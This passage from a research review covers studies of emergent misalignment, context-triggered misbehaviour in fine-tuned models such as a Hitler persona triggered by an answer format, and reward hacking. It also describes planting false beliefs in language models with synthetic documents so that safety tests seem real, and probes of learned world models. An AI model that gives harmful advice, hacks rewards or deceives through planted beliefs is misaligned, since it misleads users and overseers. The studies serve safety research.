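Dubiński and colleagues produced smaller versions of this by fine-tuning models on insecure computer code. Betley and others had earlier found that models trained to write such code without warning the user also gave harmful advice and praised Nazis in unrelated conversations, a effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, with insecure code making up 20% of the examples. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions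 less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format the answer as Python code.

These models resemble the fan learner, with code in place of the fan. All the bad examples in the mixed data involved code, so a rule that depends on code fits them. But in coding contexts, the models' harmful answers went beyond code and covered the same wide range as those of models trained on insecure code alone.

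The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats, the misalignment rate with the coding instruction was only 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, and the original model's rate was zero, but the chats had removed most of the misalignment even in the context they did not cover. This result is much milder than Anthropic's 70%, which suggests that how much survives retraining depends heavily on the original training and on the tests.

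The cue that brings a behavior back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, and included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, gives the model an innocent explanation for the odd answers so that it won't generalize from them. When tested without the instruction, most of the models almost never said they were Hitler. With it, they nearly always said so if the question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. Some also said so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

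All these tests measured only behavior. They show that the models' behavior depends on context, but not whether safety training added a wrapper around an old mechanism or changed the mechanism in some contexts but not others.

The measurements can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples reversed emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

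A model can learn to reward hack without becoming broadly misaligned. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes one such model, which learned to hack in some contexts and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar ones.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Emergent misalignment can be consistent with the wrapper finding because a small change inside a network can affect a wide range of behavior. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes small, local changes. Fine-tuning on insecure code nevertheless alters a model's answers about almost everything. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues that induced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of adjustment one can add to a layer's weights. The game-playing agent's five-line edit to its sliding doors is a similar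 case.

A model trained on bad financial advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about finance. Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model gives bad advice about everything. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data, and stable if it survives small disturbances to those weights. Dubiński and colleagues add that the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning leads to the general one by default.

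This makes sense if the model already has something like a general tendency to give good or bad advice. Reversing that tendency takes one adjustment. To give bad advice only about finance, the model must make that adjustment and also learn when to apply it. Weight decay favored the general rule in modular addition for a related reason.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They tried 29 schedules, according to the abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, all for one model and one kind of data. None produced a model that fitted the bad advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This is evidence that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution, though Soligo and colleagues did find one.

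Other results are consistent with a shared change. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason narrow data generalize so broadly as contested. It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers.

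The general solution shows that a structural revision with broad effects is not necessarily a good one. The load learner's broad rule about the lamp was useful because it captured something true about the circuit. A model that learns "give bad advice" from a few thousand financial questions has also found a simple rule that covers many unseen cases, but the rule is unwanted.

### Comparing a model before and after training

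Researchers who have both the original and the fine-tuned model can look for the change directly, which is called *model diffing*. The simplest approach compares only what the models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives both models the same 1,000 prompts, has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, and groups similar differences into hypotheses such as "gives shorter answers". This can find changes nobody thought to test for, but it cannot distinguish a wrapper from a rebuilt mechanism if both produce the same text.

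Other methods compare internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) fed unrelated web text to models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. They averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). When they added a magnified version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with investment tips.

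The researchers then asked a language-model agent to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. Given the activity differences and five test prompts, the agent identified the general topic or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These traces probably come from overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all shared a topic, so a model could reduce its error by keeping that topic active all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the effect, though some models then learned the intended material less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Researchers often test their tools on narrowly fine-tuned models, so a tool that finds the change in such a model may fail on a company's model trained on varied data.

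A *crosscoder* is meant to describe the changes concept by concept. It learns a dictionary of patterns that together reconstruct the activity of both models. Each entry has one version for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the original's version shrinks to zero, the concept seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Many entries in early crosscoders looked like this, and researchers took them for concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

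*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of these entries were misleading in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model. The standard method penalizes large entries to keep the dictionary simple, which causes two artifacts. In *complete shrinkage*, a concept is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its entry for that model to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the base model has the concept, but the dictionary describes it there with a combination of other entries.

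The researchers checked for these artifacts by measuring how well each supposedly new concept could help explain the base model's activity. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries, which largely avoided both problems. The concepts it found only in the chat model included ones for requests the model should refuse, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

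The researchers then tested whether these concepts mattered by adding them to the base model's activity and passing the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding the half that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the early words of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. Over full responses, though, the part of the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

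Even with the improved crosscoder, researchers cannot tell whether the chat model learned a new concept or started using an old one in new situations. Jain and colleagues could tell the difference because they had compiled or trained the original capability themselves and knew what to look for after fine-tuning.

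## Language models trained on facts that contradict what they knew

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model to change what it treats as true. Most models give about 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake. After training on thousands of documents that recommend 450°F, a model may well answer 450°F instead. It may have learned only to repeat that number when asked, or it may use the number wherever cake temperatures matter, as it does with its other knowledge.

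Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term *belief depth* for how closely a planted claim resembles the model's other knowledge. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3. One reason to plant false claims is to make a model believe that the situation in a safety test is real, since it may behave better than it otherwise would if it can tell it is being tested. "Believe" here means behaving as if a claim were true, whether or not the model has experiences.

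### Planting a claim with documents

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers train a model on documents that another language model has written as if the false claim were true. Slocum and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would a year on Earth still be the same length?
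2. A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tuned the model to predict the text, much as it had originally learned from the web.

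Without the tag and the web pages, models brought up the claim in conversations that had little to do with it, as one might expect from the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

The researchers compared this method with prompting and direct editing. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model reads before the user's message) and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights without ordinary training.

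| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

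The later events contradict nothing in the model's training data, so they show how planting works when there is no old belief to overcome.

### What 450°F should change

Slocum and colleagues measured depth by testing whether a model uses the claim in related reasoning, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. The table illustrates the first test with the cake claim, which they count as egregious. It gives the answers one would expect from three models that have all learned to say "450°F".

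| Task | Model that only repeats the claim | Model with an exception for cakes | Model rebuilt around the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the oven temperature for a cake | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Write code for a smart oven's cake setting | 350°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Estimate a bakery's spending on oven maintenance | Usual estimate | Usual estimate | Higher estimate, since hotter ovens wear out sooner |

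The three models should also respond differently when challenged. The model that only repeats the claim should drop it when prompted to reason from its knowledge of baking. The model with an exception might keep giving the number but fail to reconcile it with the rest of its knowledge. The rebuilt model should be able to explain the number. The internal test is less useful for distinguishing an exception from a rebuilt model, because a model can represent an isolated fact as true.

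The maintenance estimate is the most informative task, but a single answer proves little because hotter ovens make a large repair bill more likely without guaranteeing one. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* similarly defines the related beliefs it tests as those that the planted claim makes more probable but not certain, or P(B) < P(B|R) < 1, where R is the planted claim and B is the related belief. Researchers therefore need many such questions.

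The fine-tuned model used 450°F in estimates of this kind. When Slocum and colleagues planted the claim in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still arrived at 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens.

Showing that a model inferred a planted claim's consequences for itself is harder, because the description behind its training documents already contains some of them. Another planted claim says that traders unconsciously favor prices based on Fibonacci ratios. The fine-tuned model estimated tuition revenue from northeastern US graduate programs in psychology and quantitative finance at $66 million, while the prompted and edited models each estimated about $23 million. The fine-tuned model justified the demand for such programs partly by citing an invented hedge fund's 23% gain in accuracy, a detail taken from the description. The claim had affected the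 answer to a distantly related question, but partly through a memorized supporting story.

Slocum and colleagues got better evidence by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and varying how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. Models that answered direct questions similarly had therefore integrated the claim to very different degrees.

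### Which claims stayed shallow

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related reasoning | Usually, less often for egregious claims | Rarely | Usually, less often for egregious claims |
| Survival under challenge | Often collapses | Poor | Usually survives, except for some egregious claims |
| Standard internal test | Looks true, except for the most egregious claims | Poor | Looks true, except for the most egregious claims |
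| Stricter internal test | Looks false | Looks false | Looks true for all the later events and three of the five earlier ones |

Prompting and fine-tuning on synthetic documents worked about equally well until someone challenged the model. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, but the fine-tuned model still said the amendment had passed, 52% to 48%. In four-turn debates with another language model, fine-tuned models often tried to persuade their opponent.

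More reasoning made little difference. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning their own beliefs.

Egregious claims were less stable. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. When asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the same model identified it as false. The model had retained its old knowledge of gravity, and which law it used depended on the task. This looks like the context-dependent behavior of the fine-tuned networks in the previous section.

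Before planting each claim, Slocum and colleagues measured how firmly the original model held the old belief by checking how much probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

However, these scores would mostly miss a drop in confidence. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers usually discarded ambiguous answers. If training had only made a model unsure about cakes, the score would have excluded many of its hesitant answers.

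### Reading belief from internal activity

The standard internal test uses a probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. The probe usually classified claims planted by prompting or synthetic document fine-tuning as true, and the original facts as false. But prompted models gave up many of these claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

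For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, using labels that marked which statements were really true, and tested it on the one left out. If the probe could still identify a planted falsehood, the model's activity must contain some general sign that separates such claims from true ones.

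The probe may not have been detecting disbelief. When the researchers analyzed it, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something seems. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting their style. The researchers included planted true claims to rule this out, but documents about true claims may have had less reason to use such words.

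### What made the documents work

Slocum and colleagues also changed the documents to see which qualities mattered. They began with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the claim, mentioned it vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the claim and having them state it more directly each helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

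The model learned the claims about equally well whether the documents attributed them to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the model's belief in the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

More surprisingly, warning that the documents were false did little to stop the model from accepting plausible claims. One version began with a statement that it was a synthetic document meant to make language models believe something false. Another was labeled a fake from "Makebelievistan". The model could identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still led it to treat the claim as true unless the claim was egregious. Training rewards predicting the text and doesn't require the model to use its judgment about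 the source.

The researchers did prevent the belief when they trained the model on conversations that repeated the claim but included an instruction to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. As with inoculation prompting in the previous section, the instruction could account for the odd answers.

The number of documents mattered most for implausible claims. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the same amount of training, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut the belief rate for an egregious claim about programmers' comments from 80% to 50%.

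Methods that plant facts may also be less effective at changing attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment on closely related questions but not its behavior on practical tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims, so their results do not show that documents can rebuild a model's values.

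### Believing and pretending

A model can also pass many of these tests by pretending to believe a false claim. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* examined four measures from Anthropic's earlier research on synthetic documents. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents asserting that honey spoils quickly scored between 48% and 78% on these measures. The original model scored 100% on all four when told to pretend that the claim was true.

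Slocum and colleagues found that a model pretending to believe a false claim did well on ordinary questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its beliefs. The post's model kept pretending even after a warning that it had been fine-tuned on something false, so the result of this check may depend on the claim or the exact instruction.

Another way to distinguish pretending from belief is to test models in situations where a false answer could cause real harm. In these situations, Slocum and colleagues' pretending model asserted subtle falsehoods and false past events much less often than the fine-tuned models did. The forum post describes a similar test using the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and none of its models recommended bleach often. But a commenter pointed out that the fine-tuned model had barely learned the claim, so this was not a fair test of a planted belief. The post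 also describes a model that produced harmful text while treating the situation as fiction, so a harmful answer does not prove belief either.

### Beliefs set through the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before it. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

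For comparison, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. By this measure, the original model believed new claims 9% of the time on simple questions. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

Given the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model worked out that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. It came close to the comparison models on indirect questions like this one, except when they concerned events dated after its training data. Slocum and colleagues found these later events the easiest to plant, but here the model often named the prompt as its source because it had no other knowledge of them.

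The difference was larger when the user pushed back, first asking whether the model was sure and then insisting that authoritative sources said the opposite. The original model still asserted the false claim after both objections in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Further training that rewarded acting on the claim without mentioning the tag raised this to 55%. The comparison models resisted push-back even better. A later section covers how push-back affects models that haven't been trained to hold a false belief.

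Sutradhar and Roger note that their extra training might have taught the model to hide its source without changing what it believed. So they also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points toward, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.01 for true ones, while the model trained on tagged documents averaged 0.01 for both. The lens also found far fewer of these words in the trained model than in the original when false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, so the training seems to have made the model less sensitive to falsehoods in prompts generally.

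Training each comparison model on documents about a single false claim also had the side effect of making it more likely to accept unrelated fictions. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. On average, the original model gave "real" a probability of 0.8%, the model that read claims from its prompt gave it 12%, and the comparison models gave it 34%.

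Evidence in the prompt can weaken even a deeply planted belief. When Slocum and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a search result with the true account, belief in the planted claim dropped substantially. But for most kinds of claim, a search result with the false account swayed the original model about as much, so the planted facts were about as open to contradiction as the knowledge they had replaced.

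### Editing one fact and testing its consequences

*Knowledge editing* methods such as AlphaEdit try to change one stored fact directly. To make a model say that the capital of France is Rome, AlphaEdit finds a layer that seems to store the old answer and treats a weight matrix W there as a lookup table. Let k be the activity that represents France, and v the activity that leads to the answer "Rome". AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ that satisfies

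(W + Δ)k = v, with Δk₀ ≈ 0

where k₀ stands for the activity produced by other text, in this case 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. The second condition protects everything else in the table, which makes the edit close to an exception by design.

When a fact changes in the world, other facts change with it, so researchers can test whether a model's related answers change too. Suppose an edit changes a footballer's country from France to Japan. The model's answer for the capital of the footballer's country should then change from Paris to Tokyo, while its answer for the capital of France should stay the same. A model that still gives Paris as the capital of the footballer's country has learned the new country only as an isolated fact, much as Abe held his belief about Ms. Smith's vote separately from his belief about the party.

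In 2023, Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a collection of such tests, and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that passing these tests is not enough to show that a model believes a fact, since their prompted models also handled consequences well but then abandoned the claims under pressure.

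AlphaEdit is a newer method, but it still did badly in the study. It often inserted one part or consequence of a claim without the rest, and making many more edits per claim did not consistently help. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it needs short statements that link a subject to an object, and the researchers had to break whole stories into such statements. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context blurs the model's activity that AlphaEdit uses to look up the subject.

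In 2026, putting a claim in the prompt still worked better than editing a model's weights. Sutradhar and Roger tested their training method on 25 claims from RippleEdits, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable, and 25 from a fact-checking dataset. They asked the models for practical uses, consequences and estimates, and also challenged the claims. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model acted on the claims without citing the prompt about 55% of the time. Afterwards, models from three families did so 74% to 100% of the time. The claim was still in the prompt whenever the models answered, so the results show that models can apply a new fact and its consequences, but not that a weight edit can make them do so.

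## A network trained on planetary orbits

It is harder to find out which rules a network has learned by itself than to check a fact that researchers planted, because they know how a planted fact should change the model's answers to related questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a network's rules from its behavior alone. They gave a trained network a small new task and used its answers to work out which cases it treats as alike.

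Kepler predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explained many other motions. In their main example, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits very well has also learned Newton's law.

### From positions to forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each into a sequence of positions, recorded every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, on solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

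They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network filled in the rest badly.

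In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its answers.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's answers (force is proportional to this) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
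| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The network probably doesn't compute any of them, but they show that its answers did not follow one simple law. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

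This comparison favors the simple method, because the network had to infer the masses from the positions. A small planet's path barely depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor. To help, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can both be inferred from their motion. The search again returned a wrong law, in which the force shrinks exponentially with distance.

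### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's situation. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues designed the *inductive bias probe*, which works as follows when there are only a few possible situations:

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input to a *state*.
2. They give each state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on a few labeled inputs.
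3. They record the labels that the copy gives to other inputs.
4. They repeat this with new random labels and fresh copies. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.

If the network tracks the state, two inputs in the same state should always get the same label, and two inputs in different states should get the same label only by chance. *R-IB*, the inductive bias toward respecting state, is how often inputs in the same state get the same label. *D-IB*, the inductive bias toward distinguishing state, is 1 minus how often inputs in different states get the same label.

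Suppose someone walks along a line of numbered positions, starting at 1. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" leads to position 3. The table shows how often two networks would give each pair the same label.

| Pair of inputs | Same position? | Network that tracks position | Network that uses only the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" and "right, right, left" | Yes | Always | About half the time |
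| "right" and "right, right" | No | About half the time | Always |

The network that uses only the last move does badly on both measures. Both are needed because a network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Even a perfect network gives two different positions the same label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

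Researchers ran the probe on networks trained on a line with five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer had an R-IB of only 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

An orbit's state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The labels are therefore numbers calculated from the state, and the researchers checked whether similar states got similar predictions. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

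### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and the arrangement of the tiles determines which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

The probe suggests that the networks group boards partly by their legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of different boards that allowed different moves and 0.46 for pairs that allowed the same moves. All five types of network showed a gap in this direction. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, and it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. Such a network can predict moves well but fail at a task that depends on the squares it gets wrong.

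*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this grouping to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for the next move. Squares that don't affect the next move may still affect later ones. The paper finds that preparing for later predictions helps keep the network's representation of the board coherent.

But the probe can miss useful knowledge. The transformer trained on Othello had about the same R-IB as an untrained one, 0.70 against 0.71, and a lower D-IB, 0.62 against 0.84. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to say which color had more tiles, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so the trained network had clearly learned something about the board. The probe may have missed this partly because it used only 210 openings, all containing the same ten moves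 in different orders. Across networks, though, better probe scores tended to go with better results on new tasks.

### Probing before and after a contradiction

Vafa and colleagues did not train their networks on data that contradicted what the networks had learned and then probe them again. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would probe copies of a network, train the original on contradicting data, and then probe copies of the result. They would need copies because the probe changes the weights. They would also need a control network, trained for just as long on data that contradict nothing, since further training alone might change how a network extrapolates.

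Suppose a network has learned about the lamp from records that list every appliance in the room. Before the failures, it should treat presses the same whether the fan is on or off, so its copies should give both the same arbitrary label. If the failures only lower its confidence, this should not change. If it learns the fan rule, its copies should give the two different labels, and presses with the heater on should get the fan-off label. If it learns the load rule, presses with the heater on should get the fan-on label. The researchers could tell these revisions apart by the labels, without having the network predict whether the lamp will light.

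The probe would miss other revisions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the candidate world model, so it cannot detect a revision nobody thought of. The probe also tests which cases a network groups together, and a structural revision can leave those groups unchanged. Suppose researchers retrained the orbit network on planets whose gravity weakens slightly faster with distance than Newton's law says, so that every perihelion advances as Mercury's does. The state would still be masses, positions and velocities. A network could switch to the new law and get the same probe score as before, so the researchers would also have to test its force predictions.

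### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network's weights and trained only a linear readout, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The readout's predictions correlated with the true values at more than 0.90, even in systems outside the range of the training data. With fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05, and the network's deeper layers had lost features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

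Internò and colleagues also fitted a formula to the readout and recovered the inverse-square form. A high correlation alone would not have identified the law, because even 1/r correlates with 1/r² at 0.99 for distances spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, the networks predicted the next state poorly and the frozen readouts failed. A fully fine-tuned network still estimated the gas's energy with an average error of only 18%, apparently because it had learned the task during fine-tuning.

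These results weaken the claim that the orbit network contained nothing like Newton's law. They do not show that it used the law to predict orbits, because a readout can find information that a network does not use. The readout and fine-tuning results could both be right, in which case the network contained information about forces but did not use it when fine-tuned to predict them. Swaroop's modular addition networks had a similar gap between what they contained and how they behaved. Anyone looking for a revision after a contradiction would benefit from trying both frozen readouts and fine-tuning, on separate copies of the network.

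### Training a network to compute forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each one, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbors. In the network they released, the best linear map from symbols to positions had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone an inverse-square force.

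Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than bins. Small errors then built up until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. To teach the networks to correct such errors, they added random noise to the past positions during training. With both changes, the networks predicted orbits better than networks trained on bins, but they still did not represent forces precisely.

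The last change was to limit how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. With the sun at the origin and a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − GM × (current position / r³) × Δt²

where M is the sun's mass. In other words, the planet repeats its last step, and gravity bends the path toward the sun.

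| Positions the network could see | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that receive many past positions appear to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. They made better long-range predictions than the networks that receive only a few, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by its predictions would therefore favor one that doesn't represent force precisely.

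Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from linear readouts, which have the limits already described. They also used the same solar mass in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass. The researchers altered what Chu and colleagues would call the hard core by changing the training conditions in advance, not because anything had contradicted the networks.

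Newer studies have added training goals to next-token prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages it to summarize the past in a compact state. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues trained orbit networks to predict physical quantities as well. Predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the networks' forecasts. The researchers also taught networks to predict forces from 25 examples per orbit, then tested them without further training on orbits with a different shape or star mass. A training goal based on how a planet's representation changes over time helped the networks predict the force's direction in these tests. But better estimates of physical quantities did not always improve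 long-range forecasts.

Researchers can also build the physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network designed around his laws of motion. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that imposing physics too rigidly can suppress the effect a scientist hopes to find. For example, a network forced to obey Newton's law of gravitation could not learn the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, which that law doesn't account for.

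### Exploring a world, then facing a changed one

Agents can take a similar test without fine-tuning. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure in which an agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward. The agent can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It then faces a task in an altered version of the environment, and its score depends only on what it does there.

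AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include simple games and simulations of things such as plant growth. Each has three tasks, for a total of 129:

- **Hidden cells:** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered, and chooses from six options for what is there at the end.
- **Change detection:** One rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent must report the earliest step at which the change shows.
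- **Planning:** The agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

In change detection, reporting the correct step or the one before it scores 1, and reporting any earlier step scores 0. Late reports get partial credit. If the change comes at step 10, reporting step 20 scores about 0.71, reporting step 30 scores about 0.44, and no late report scores below about 0.20.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. Each model tried each task once.

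| Model | Overall | Hidden cells | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
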